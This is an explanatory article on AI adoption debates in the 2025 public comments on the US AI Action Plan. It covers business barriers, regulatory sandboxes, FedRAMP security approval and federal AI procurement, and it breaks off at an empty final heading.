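# AI adoption by business and government in the 2025 request for comments on the US AI Action Plan

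## The request for comments and who answered it

America's AI Action Plan is a set of policy recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that the White House published on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In February of that year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public what the plan should contain, listing the "application and use" of AI by businesses and government as one topic. This is usually called adoption, which means using existing AI tools in an organisation's work rather than developing them. Some commenters wanted the government to clear obstacles to adoption, others wanted safeguards on it, and many wrote about how federal agencies buy AI. In April, after the comments had closed, the White House budget office issued two memos on federal agencies' own use and purchase of AI.

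That budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), directs federal agencies through its memos. OSTP advises the president and coordinates policy on science and technology, but cannot give other agencies orders. The comments and the plan also often mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the General Services Administration (GSA). NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards that companies may follow or ignore. GSA arranges purchasing for other federal agencies.

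The Action Plan is an OSTP document, so it is advisory and has no legal force or direct authority over what the government does, as Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan noted in an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The White House also released three executive orders that do bind agencies, on "woke" AI in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. A recommendation that appears only in the plan takes effect when an agency with the power to act on it does so.

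### The executive order and the request

The process began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Three days earlier he had revoked President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The new order's one-sentence policy is for the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

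In Section 4 of the order, Trump gave three of his advisers (on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security) 180 days to submit an action plan to achieve this policy. They had to work with other officials and agency heads, but the section didn't require them to consult the public. In Section 5, he gave the director of OMB 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it, "as necessary" to make them consistent with the same policy.

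OSTP then consulted the public through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February. A request for information is a government notice that invites comment before officials write a policy. This one lists about twenty topics, from chips and data centres to export controls. The sixth, "application and use (either in the private sector or by government)", is the only mention of adoption as such. "Procurement", meaning government purchasing, is a separate item near the end of the list.

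In the notice, OSTP encouraged respondents to "suggest concrete AI policy actions" on the topics it listed or on any other, but it asked no questions. It did not ask what stops a hospital or a bank from using AI, which sectors lag, or which government uses need safeguards, and it defined no sectors. The law firm Mintz, in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), called the request "open ended", which seems fair. This openness makes the replies harder to read as a poll. Each respondent chose what to write about and had at most 15 pages, so a company that did not mention AI in schools, for example, may have had no view on it or may have run out of room.

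The notice's tone also favoured lighter regulation. OSTP wrote that the plan would ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and that the revoked Biden order had hampered innovation in this way. Organisations that wanted to be heard had some reason to phrase their requests in similar terms.

### Agreement and influence

The order of events limits what anyone can infer from a match between a comment and a later policy.

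| Date (2025) | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | 0 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 6 February | 14 | OSTP's request for comments appears |
| 15 March | 51 | Comments close |
| 24 March | 60 | OMB's deadline for revising its memos |
| 3 April | 70 | OMB issues memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
| 24 April | 91 | OSTP publishes the comments |
| 23 July | 181 | The White House publishes the Action Plan |

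Suppose a software company asked in March for simpler federal purchasing, and OMB's April memo on purchasing favoured it. The company's request would not necessarily have influenced the memo, because the president had ordered OMB to rewrite it, and had set the direction of the rewrite, two weeks before OSTP asked for comments. OMB and the company may have arrived at the same idea separately, or the company may have read the executive order and asked for what it expected to get.

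The comments could still have influenced the memos. OMB had 19 days between the close of comments and the release of the memos. Trump had also told OMB to revise the memos in coordination with his assistant for science and technology, a post held by OSTP's director, so there was a route from the comments to the memos. But OSTP had promised to consider the comments in developing the Action Plan, and did not mention the memos. NITRD, the federal coordination office for computing research that collected the replies, later said they would also be used to update the government's strategic plan for AI research. A match in content is not enough to show that a comment changed a memo. That would take other evidence, such as a draft from before 15 March that OMB altered afterwards.

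The government had the comments for four months before it published the Action Plan, so they could have influenced it. Any influence is hard to trace, however, because every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". The plan could therefore include an idea or a phrase from a comment without acknowledging the source.

Research on federal rulemaking offers a loose guide to how much comments usually matter. An agency making a binding rule must by law consider the comments it receives, but the Action Plan is not a rule, and OSTP was bound only by its own promise. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports conflicting findings. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters,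 especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. If so, even an explicit acknowledgement is weak evidence that a comment had influence, and the Action Plan gives readers less evidence than that.

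### Who answered

Mintz reported on 21 March that OSTP had received 8,755 comments. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. The White House presented the "huge volume" as a sign of deep public interest in AI.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted all 10,068 submissions with the help of AI and published the results as *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It attributed 9,313 submissions, about 93%, to individuals. Around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. IFP judged more than 90% to be very short, negative and without policy substance, and about 40% were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym.

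Thousands of people took the trouble to tell the government that they object to AI companies training on creative work, and their views should not be dismissed. But Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) claim too much in *The People Have Spoken* when they call the comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", because the commenters selected themselves and are not a sample of the public. Organised campaigns may also account for part of such totals. Tran and colleagues, who studied comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, reproduce two nearly identical letters attacking copyright exceptions for AI companies, one from an animation artist and one from a small-business owner. They removed such letters from their data, citing earlier work in which mass campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules.

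The organisations' comments matter most for adoption. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from them, about 6.6 each. It tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. Government procurement has 476 recommendations, about a tenth of the total, compared with 1,129 for infrastructure, 662 for talent and education, and 194 for export controls. Companies that use or sell AI without building the most advanced models wrote about procurement more than other kinds of organisation did.

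IFP's published analysis gives no figure for how many organisations raised AI adoption. Its nearest topic is procurement, which covers only one way AI comes into use, and only in government. A proposal to help small manufacturers use AI could be classed under education, regulation or market effects, depending on how its author framed it. Commenters clearly did care about adoption. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, listed domestic adoption among the core themes in its roundup of selected submissions.

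The figure of 476 is a count of recommendations, not supporters, so one company with five ideas about federal contracts adds as much to it as five companies with one idea each. A trade association that speaks for thousands of firms may add only one. The topic tags also don't record which side a commenter took. According to IFP, most of the 194 recommendations on export controls were for stronger or more effective controls, but many were for looser ones, and all of them carry the same tag. The 476 therefore shows at most that procurement was a common concern among organisations that chose to write. Finding out whether a particular change had support requires reading the recommendations and seeing who made them.

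IFP also recorded which part of government each recommendation addressed, if the commenter named one. The Department of Commerce led with about 12%, and NIST, which is part of Commerce, was the most frequently named single office, at about 6%. OSTP had 5.5%. IFP gives no figure for OMB or GSA, although between them they set most of the terms on which agencies buy AI.

Carvão and colleagues, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, studied the outlooks behind the comments. They read 45 responses closely: 16 from large technology firms, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital, 6 from industry associations, 3 from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set of respondents into three groups and to give each comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist"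 or "Safety Advocate". After correcting some results by hand, they counted 16 comments from large technology firms, 249 from smaller ones (venture capital included) and 9,318 from what they called civil society. They discarded the remaining 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

"Civil society" is a misleading name for that last group, at least for anyone interested in adoption. It takes in nearly all the individuals, but also trade associations, state governments and every company whose main business is not technology. JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and Johnson & Johnson are all in it. These are the businesses that would be doing the adopting, and in the totals they sit with illustrators who want AI development to stop. (That the figure of 9,318 is so close to IFP's 9,313 individuals is a coincidence; the two groups are not the same.)

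The worldview labels are less reliable than the group totals. In a trial run, Gemini and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time, though both could be wrong even where they agreed. Carvão and colleagues refined their instructions after that trial. Under the final version, the model applies the label "National Security Hawk" to any comment that stresses American leadership in relation to international competition or the national interest. Since OSTP had asked how to sustain American dominance, a respondent could get that label just by repeating the language of the question. The labels also don't show where a respondent stands on a particular proposal. An "Accelerationist", for example, might favour faster security approval for government software or might have no view on it.

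Microsoft described trust as a prerequisite for broad adoption of AI, and civil-society groups also treated trust as something that has to come first. But they disagreed about policy. Microsoft, like IBM, wanted trust to rest largely on NIST's standards and existing law, whereas the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted bias audits with legal force. The close reading is more useful here because a tally of themes would group these responses together and miss the disagreement.

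The IAPP's analysis is the only one of the three that compares the comments with the finished plan. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan worked from 755 comments by organisations and academics, which is exactly the total minus the comments IFP attributed to individuals. They found that the plan reflected three large trends in those comments: education and training in AI, investment in data centres and energy, and collaboration between government and industry. They put these under the heading "Wishes granted", which suggests that the comments influenced the plan. On training, however, the plan cites two executive orders that Trump had already signed, so that request was policy before the plan existed. The comparison is also impressionistic, because Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan write of "many" and "numerous" organisations and give no count for any theme.

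Their list of what the plan left out includes three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. These omissions are harder to explain by coincidence, and they show that popularity among commenters was not enough to get a request into the plan. Even organisations that shared the administration's wish for faster development saw some need for guardrails, according to the IAPP. This gap is narrower for government than for business, because OMB's memo M-25-21 had already set minimum practices in April for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

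## Business adoption: barriers, regulatory sandboxes and AI Centers of Excellence

Commenters who wanted businesses to use more AI disagreed about the barriers. Business groups and venture investors blamed regulation, above all the prospect of a different AI law in every state. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson pointed to a lack of trust and shared standards, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the government lacked a deliberate policy for spreading the technology. These explanations could all be partly right, but they lead to different remedies, since repealing a state law would not help a factory that can't afford robots.

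### What holds firms back

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a large business lobby, argued in its March comment that existing law already covers many uses of AI. It restated its 2023 proposal to review those laws first and add rules only where they leave gaps. In comments that Carvão and colleagues quote, the venture investor True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass", and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm, said that differing state laws were especially hard on start-ups. Both spoke mainly for companies that build and sell AI. Their argument bears on adoption indirectly, since a start-up that spends money on compliance has less to spend on products for others to use.

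The Chamber relies on its own survey for evidence about the businesses that would use those products. According to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025), 65% of small businesses surveyed worried about complying with various state laws, 14 percentage points more than a year earlier. Only 31% felt well prepared for proposed laws that would make them disclose their use of AI, assess its risks and have people oversee important decisions. Yet by the Chamber's figures, small businesses' use of generative AI rose from 40% in 2024 to nearly 60% in 2025. State laws may still deter particular uses, such as AI in hiring, but the survey measured worry about the laws, not how many projects firms gave up because of them.

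The Chamber was more specific in October 2025, when it answered a second OSTP request, this one about regulation. One of its examples is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. A complex model may predict defaults well without producing reasons that a person can understand, so the lender may settle for a simpler one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use complex models under their own internal controls. The requirement to give reasons is a real barrier, but it also protects applicants, who can learn from those reasons that, for example, the bank had the wrong income on file. Other items on the Chamber's list, such as a rule that requires paper copies of medication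 guides, have little to do with AI.

Microsoft distinguished trust in how AI performs from trust that an organisation can deploy it successfully, and asked the government to fund NIST properly so that its measurement work could support both. Johnson & Johnson wanted voluntary standards for AI in health care, tied to clinical validity and meaningful outcomes. The reasoning is plausible, because a hospital can't easily check a vendor's claims and a shared test would let it compare products. The survey evidence is thin, however. Mexico Business News' *Microsoft Is Betting on Governance to Shape the Future of AI* cites a Microsoft-commissioned survey in which just over 30% of respondents named a lack of governance and risk-management tools as the main barrier to adoption. Microsoft sells such tools, and most respondents presumably named a different barrier.

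Hodan Omaar (2025) argued in the Center for Data Innovation's comment that AI adoption won't spread on its own. She cited the British government's "Scan → Pilot → Scale" approach as a model. Under it, officials look for promising uses, try them in public services and expand the ones that work. She proposed that US federal agencies and industry write a strategy for each sector that would set out how it should use AI, give firms clear guidance and remove unnecessary rules. Agencies would also set "grand challenges", or very ambitious goals for changing an industry. Her main example was a National AI Robotics Challenge for manufacturing, where she thought high costs and difficult integration kept firms from using robots.

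Omaar also expected markets to neglect some valuable uses. A better way of allocating hospital beds is less obviously profitable than a new drug, even though administration takes nearly a third of American health spending. She acknowledged that some existing tools were flawed, and described a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin whose insurer used an AI model to decide how long to cover his care after a fall, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. She argued for fixing such systems and continuing to use AI. The case also helps explain why patients might distrust AI, which was Microsoft's concern.

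The GenAI Collective (2025) called access to data the greatest bottleneck to AI innovation, citing a survey and interviews within its own network. Omaar proposed a National Data Foundation to fund datasets that AI systems can use, including in areas where good data does not yet exist.

### The Action Plan's diagnosis

In the "Enable AI Adoption" section of its AI Action Plan (2025), the White House said the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the supply of AI tools. It named health care as an especially slow sector and attributed slow adoption to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. It thought a coordinated federal effort could help create a "try-first" culture in American industry.

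The White House accepted parts of each of the main accounts without ranking them. It focused on large organisations, while the Chamber's figures and complaints concern small ones. Michael Richards of the Chamber still welcomed the plan and wrote that it reflected many core principles of the March comment.

To influence state laws, the plan would have OMB work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding so that they consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where state rules may make it less effective. This might discourage states from passing new laws, but a hospital in a state that already has one would still have to obey it.

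The White House recommended several "domain-specific efforts" on standards, led by NIST, in areas such as health care, energy and agriculture. NIST would bring together companies, public bodies and researchers to speed up national standards for AI systems and to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". For instance, researchers could time hospital staff writing discharge summaries with and without an AI tool, counting the time spent correcting its mistakes, to get information that a vendor's test scores can't provide. These efforts resemble Omaar's sector strategies, but the adoption section contains no grand challenges and no targets or deadlines for business adoption.

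### Counting the businesses that use AI

The size of the adoption problem depends heavily on how one measures adoption. In its March comment, the Chamber cited figures from its own September 2024 report that 98% of small businesses used "some form of an AI tool" and 40% used generative AI. If the first figure is the right measure, small businesses have almost no adoption problem left.

The Census Bureau's rate for roughly the same period was about 6%. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5.4% of firms in the Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used AI in February 2024. Based on firms' own expectations, the rate would reach about 6.6% by early autumn. The Bureau surveyed both large and small firms, but this can't explain the gap because most American firms are small.

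The wording of the questions explains much more. The Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, while the Chamber's phrase covers any AI tool for any function. A bakery could count towards both the 98% and the 40% if its accounting software sorts receipts automatically and its owner asked a chatbot to write an advertisement last month. Because it doesn't use AI to make bread, it could also truthfully answer no to the Census question.

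The Census Bureau's rate of business AI use has risen well above its 2024 level, partly because the survey changed. In late 2025 the Bureau widened its question to cover AI use in any business function, so a baker would now answer yes in a week when she used a chatbot for her business. Comparing the new rate with the 2024 rate therefore overstates the growth.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

The first recommendation in the plan's adoption section is to set up "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence". Aaron Mak's *Trump is all-in on AI sandboxes. Do they work?* (2025) notes that people in technology usually use "sandbox" to mean a closed environment for testing software. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a product under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed or specially applied rules. It is easy to confuse with other arrangements that help firms test AI.

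| Arrangement | What a firm gets | Do the rules change? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised trial with an end date | Yes, or the regulator agrees how it will apply them |
| Testbed | A realistic setting and equipment for tests | No |
| Legal waiver | Permission not to follow a particular rule | Yes, with or without a supervised trial |
| Shared research centre | Pooled staff, computing and data | No |

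One of the Chamber's October requests shows how a sandbox could work. Banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government, and the Chamber said current rules require people to review and file these reports. It suggested pilot programmes for low-risk AI models. A regulator could let a few banks file some reports automatically for a year, have staff check a sample, and then decide whether to change the rule for all banks. A testbed could measure the model's accuracy on old transactions, but it wouldn't allow the bank to file reports with it.

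### Sandboxes in the comments

Christopher Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's comment, used the word "sandbox" for two different proposals. In the first, the government would set up "sandbox and testing capabilities" on the secure premises of federal agencies. AI companies could volunteer to take part, and officials would learn about the risks of new systems and about capabilities that serve national interests. This testing is closer to a testbed than to a regulatory sandbox, since it does not require anyone to relax a rule. However, OpenAI presented the wider partnership as an exchange in which companies would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures.

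OpenAI's second proposal was a sandbox for American start-ups. Companies that joined would receive protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law this way would take an act of Congress. Its example of a state rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. That bill was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train. Few start-ups train models on that scale, and relief from such a law would do little for a clinic or bank that only wants to use a model.

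The General Catalyst Institute asked for more investment in "AI Centers of Excellence". Carvão and colleagues report this request alongside workforce development, applied research, and partnerships with community colleges and trade schools. This context suggests that the institute was proposing shared centres for research and training, without special legal treatment for the firms that use them. The institute also wanted relief from state laws, but through a single national standard.

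### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House joined the Institute's phrase, "AI Centers of Excellence", and the more familiar "regulatory sandboxes" with "or". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* treats them as two names for one thing. They could also be alternatives, in which case an agency could claim to have followed the recommendation by opening a research centre without relaxing any rules. The plan separately recommends AI testbeds under the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which suggests that the White House meant sandboxes to offer more than a place to run tests, though it never defined the term.

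Researchers, start-ups and established enterprises could all take part, and the sentence contains no test of company size or product risk. Participants could deploy AI tools quickly, but in return they would have to commit to "open sharing of data and results". That commitment is demanding if "open" means public, because a hospital could publish how often an AI tool missed a fracture but could not simply post the patients' scans. If participants only had to share with the regulator and each other, more firms might join, but outsiders would learn less.

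The White House expected regulators to make these efforts possible. Its examples were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. NIST would support them with its work on evaluating AI. The White House did not specify which rules the regulators should relax, for how long, who would pay for the sandboxes, or who would compensate a patient or investor harmed during a trial. These choices largely determine what a sandbox is worth to a firm. An FDA exemption, for example, would not by itself protect a hospital from a malpractice suit under state law.

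General Catalyst's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the sandboxes to founders as a "unique opportunity" for health-care AI companies. It also calls a General Catalyst subsidiary, which connects health systems with companies in the firm's portfolio, "a health innovation sandbox". The paper mentions no relaxed rules for this commercial partnership, and General Catalyst, as an investor, has reason to use the term loosely.

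### Evidence and objections

The best-known sandbox, opened by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2016, lets financial firms try new products on a limited number of customers. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied whether joining it helped young companies raise money. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. Since the regulator picks the participants, they might have raised more money anyway. To address this, the economists also compared earlier entrants with later ones, and participants with similar firms that never joined, and the results held in both comparisons.

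This is fairly good evidence that a sandbox can help start-ups find investors. It is much less informative about adoption by large, established organisations, which was the White House's main concern. The study also did not measure whether customers were harmed.

Critics of AI sandboxes in the United States have focused on proposals in Congress. The best known is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced in September 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that the bill would let AI companies apply for waivers or modifications of federal rules for up to two years, renewable to a maximum of ten. Applicants would have to explain their product's benefits, its foreseeable risks and how they plan to reduce them. OSTP would manage the programme, whereas under the Action Plan regulators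 would enable the sandboxes.

The most serious objection is that consumers would lose protection. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Jakub Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, also places it in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI, but credits it with enabling policy experiments. Cruz replies that companies would operate in "a defined space bounded by guardrails". They would have to disclose publicly that they were in the sandbox and notify regulators within 72 hours if harm occurred. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* adds that sandboxes suit areas where existing rules might constrain new uses of AI.

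Cruz's reply is only partly convincing. A report within 72 hours can limit further damage, but many of the rules that could be waived exist to prevent harm. The waivers can also last too long. Two years may be enough to learn whether a rule is necessary, but a company can keep its waiver for ten, which comes close to repealing the rule for that company.

Sandboxes also risk favouritism, because a company with a waiver can sell a product that its competitors can't. The British results suggest that admission also attracts investment, which makes this concern more pressing. Open applications and published criteria would help, and so would the Action Plan's requirement to share results, if it let competitors learn from a trial they had not joined.

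However, firms may refuse to share. OpenAI asked in its comment for "strong protections for any company information shared" with the government, which fits poorly with open sharing of data and results. The White House proposed no compromise, but a workable one might be to publish error rates and reports of harm while keeping customer records and model details confidential.

### What exists by late 2026

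OSTP carried out one of the plan's recommendations on 26 September 2025, when it published a request for information on federal rules that hinder AI. Unlike the February request, this one asked specific questions about which rules were outdated, unclear or incompatible with the way AI works, and about how agencies could make more use of waivers and experimental powers they already had. The Chamber replied that agencies rarely used those powers for AI. If so, regulators could start some sandboxes without waiting for Congress, but they could not waive state law.

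The request changed no rules by itself, and the plan left "appropriate action" to the agencies concerned. The Department of Health and Human Services responded to the plan's priorities with another consultation. In January 2026 it asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and it received nearly 500 submissions (National Law Review, 2026). TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* describes testimony for a House hearing on 30 June 2026 in which the Chamber repeated its original complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

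The FDA has come closest to a sandbox with TEMPO, a pilot it announced in December 2025. The agency can hold off enforcing certain requirements for selected digital health devices for chronic conditions while their makers collect data on how patients fare. The pilot is not specific to AI. In the same month, NIST announced two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. One is for manufacturing productivity and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The manufacturing centre fits the plan's aim of raising productivity in particular sectors, though manufacturing was not among the White House's examples.

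LegisLetter's *S. 2750* showed no Senate action on the SANDBOX Act between its referral to Cruz's committee on 10 September 2025 and May 2026. Provisions for a federal AI sandbox have since appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about regulating cryptocurrency markets. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate in August 2026 to remove them.

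## Buying AI for government: security approval, contracts and memo M-25-22

A business can often sign its staff up for an AI tool the same day, but a federal agency usually needs a security approval for the product, a decision by one of its own officials to accept the remaining risk, and a contract. OpenAI wanted this whole process to go faster, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to have a say before agencies adopted certain tools. OMB's April 2025 memo on purchasing, M-25-22, dealt mainly with contracts, and the changes to security approval came from elsewhere.

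### From request to working tool

A vendor that wants to sell a benefits agency a cloud-based chatbot, for example to help staff draft letters, normally needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is part of GSA. FedRAMP is meant to assess a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the results. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), AI vendors also needed an agency to sponsor them before they could enter the process, a requirement that GSA planned to drop. The requirement favoured companies that already had government customers.

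An official at the benefits agency must then issue an "authorization to operate", a formal decision that the system is secure enough for that agency's data and purposes. OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), restates this existing requirement for AI. Under a 2022 law, agencies should generally accept products that FedRAMP has already approved. But they can still ask for more, as Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) points out, so FedRAMP approval doesn't guarantee a quick start.

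The agency can award the contract through its own competition or order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products on terms GSA has already negotiated. Staff can work on the contract during the security reviews, so the delays partly overlap.

### OpenAI's figures and its proposed waiver

In OpenAI's comment, Lehane said the FedRAMP process takes 12 to 18 months, compared with a commercial standard of one to three months. He cited no source for these figures, and OpenAI stood to gain from a shorter process. But Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer made a similar complaint when the White House (2025) announced the April memos, blaming slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

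Lehane proposed a faster path for AI tools that met set criteria. Some of the criteria he suggested bear directly on security, such as SOC 2, a common commercial audit of how a company protects data, and a recent independent attempt to break into the system, with every finding addressed. Another was that the company's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. A high MMLU score is not evidence that a vendor can keep tax records safe, and the rule would exclude firms that build on someone else's model. Lehane also listed a facility clearance, which companies need for classified work, although he complained elsewhere in the comment that getting one can take a year or longer. Requiring it could use up most of the time the new path was meant to save.

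His other idea was to let agencies test AI tools on real data, possibly under a temporary waiver from FedRAMP. Suppose full approval of a service would take 15 months. With a waiver, the benefits agency might take three months to review commercial audit reports and run its own checks, then start using the service while FedRAMP finished its review. The agency would have the tool 12 months sooner, which is roughly the time saving OpenAI claimed.

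During those 12 months, the vendor would still have to meet FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements, and the agency would carry out "standard due diligence" before actual use. But the agency would not have a completed government assessment, and monitoring for new problems may not reveal a protection that was missing from the start. If the agency loaded claimants' files in month four and reviewers found a serious flaw in month ten, the files would have been exposed for six months. The waiver would therefore move risk to the agency, whose officials would have to accept it on less evidence. The waiver would be easier to defend for public or invented data.

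### FedRAMP 20x and the cost of speed

GSA announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025, the same month that OpenAI sent its comment. FedRAMP (2025) attributed the changes to the law and to an OMB memo, M-24-15, which predates the request for comments, so OpenAI probably did not prompt them. Vendors used to describe their security in long written accounts. Under 20x, they report on "Key Security Indicators", which measure outcomes and can often be checked by software. For example, a vendor that once wrote a paragraph about its login rules might now supply data showing that every employee's account follows them.

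In August 2025, GSA (2025) gave priority to conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers. Vendors had to show demand within government, be on the Multiple Award Schedule and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. FedRAMP first listed ChatGPT Enterprise, which had demand from more than five large agencies and came with a guarantee that government data would be kept separate. Lehane got a criteria-based path, though with different criteria and without the waiver. The demand test favours products that officials already know, so it does little to help start-ups.

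Approval took longer than planned. OpenAI expected to pass at the Low level, meant for data whose loss would do limited harm, by early November. In December GSA was still waiting for its first three Low approvals under the priority track. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise had passed at the Moderate level. This was about eight months after the priority track opened, still less than the 12 to 18 months the company had complained of.

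FedRAMP finalised its rules for 20x in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). By early November, the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full "Class C" certification, which roughly corresponds to the old Moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). The same article reports that ChatGPT held a pilot version and that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. No product yet had a 20x certification equivalent to the old High level.

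OpenAI maintains that the faster approval did not weaken security. In its 2025 comment it saw "no clear evidence" that the slower process protected government data better, but a lack of evidence does not show that the extra months were useless. In 2026 it wrote that its own approval "did not require choosing between speed and rigor". It had just passed, so it had an interest in defending the process.

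There is still a good argument that some of the speed doesn't weaken security. Waiting for a sponsor doesn't make a product safer, and an automated check can run every day, while a written description goes out of date. However, the priority track began with Low approvals, so part of the early speed came from meeting a lower standard. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that vendors don't have to include every Key Security Indicator in a yearly independent assessment until January 2027.

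A proper test of whether faster approval weakens security would compare security incidents, or flaws discovered later, among products approved by the old and new routes. FedRAMP is some way from being able to do this. In a blog post that Will quotes, it said agencies were already using pilot-approved products widely, but that it lacked the data to demonstrate this. The claim that faster approval does not weaken security is plausible for 20x, which changes how reviewers check a product, but much weaker for the waiver, which would have let agencies use a product before reviewers had finished.

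### Proposals for contracts and public scrutiny

OpenAI also wanted more flexible contracting. Lehane suggested wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules, so that agencies could buy from leading AI labs and "not just their legacy IT providers". This could help a lab that has never dealt with federal contracting. But those rules exist partly to ensure fair competition, and the companies best placed to negotiate special agreements may be the ones agencies already want.

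Omaar proposed that OMB write voluntary standard contract terms for AI. She argued that agencies and vendors struggle to agree because they lack common definitions of basic licensing terms. She also noted that federal AI contracts go largely to companies in Virginia and New York, which she took as a sign that familiarity with the system counts for more than quality. Standard terms would save small vendors legal fees but wouldn't get their products through security approval.

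Finally, she argued that American agencies might otherwise fall back on the European Union's model clauses. One of these requires complete, error-free training data, which she considered often impractical. This is her least persuasive reason, because she gave no example of an American agency using the European clauses.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, worried that agencies were already buying AI too quickly. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) calls for public notice and comment before an agency adopts an AI tool that informs decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Agencies often have to consult the public before they change eligibility rules, and EFF argued that they should do the same before adopting a tool that affects eligibility. It said consultation would help to "weed out bogus products"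 before the government paid for them. EFF also asked that agencies favour tools developed on open-source principles, which outsiders can inspect.

EFF did not ask for consultation on every purchase, so its proposal conflicts with OpenAI's position less than it first appears to. An agency could buy a transcription tool without consultation, for example. But the word "informs" is ambiguous. A general chatbot that summarises a disability claim for a caseworker arguably informs the decision, even if the agency bought it to write emails. Vendors also update their models every few months, and EFF did not explain whether each new version would need a new consultation. A workable rule might require consultation when an agency adopts a particular use, and again if it changes that use substantially.

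### What M-25-22 requires

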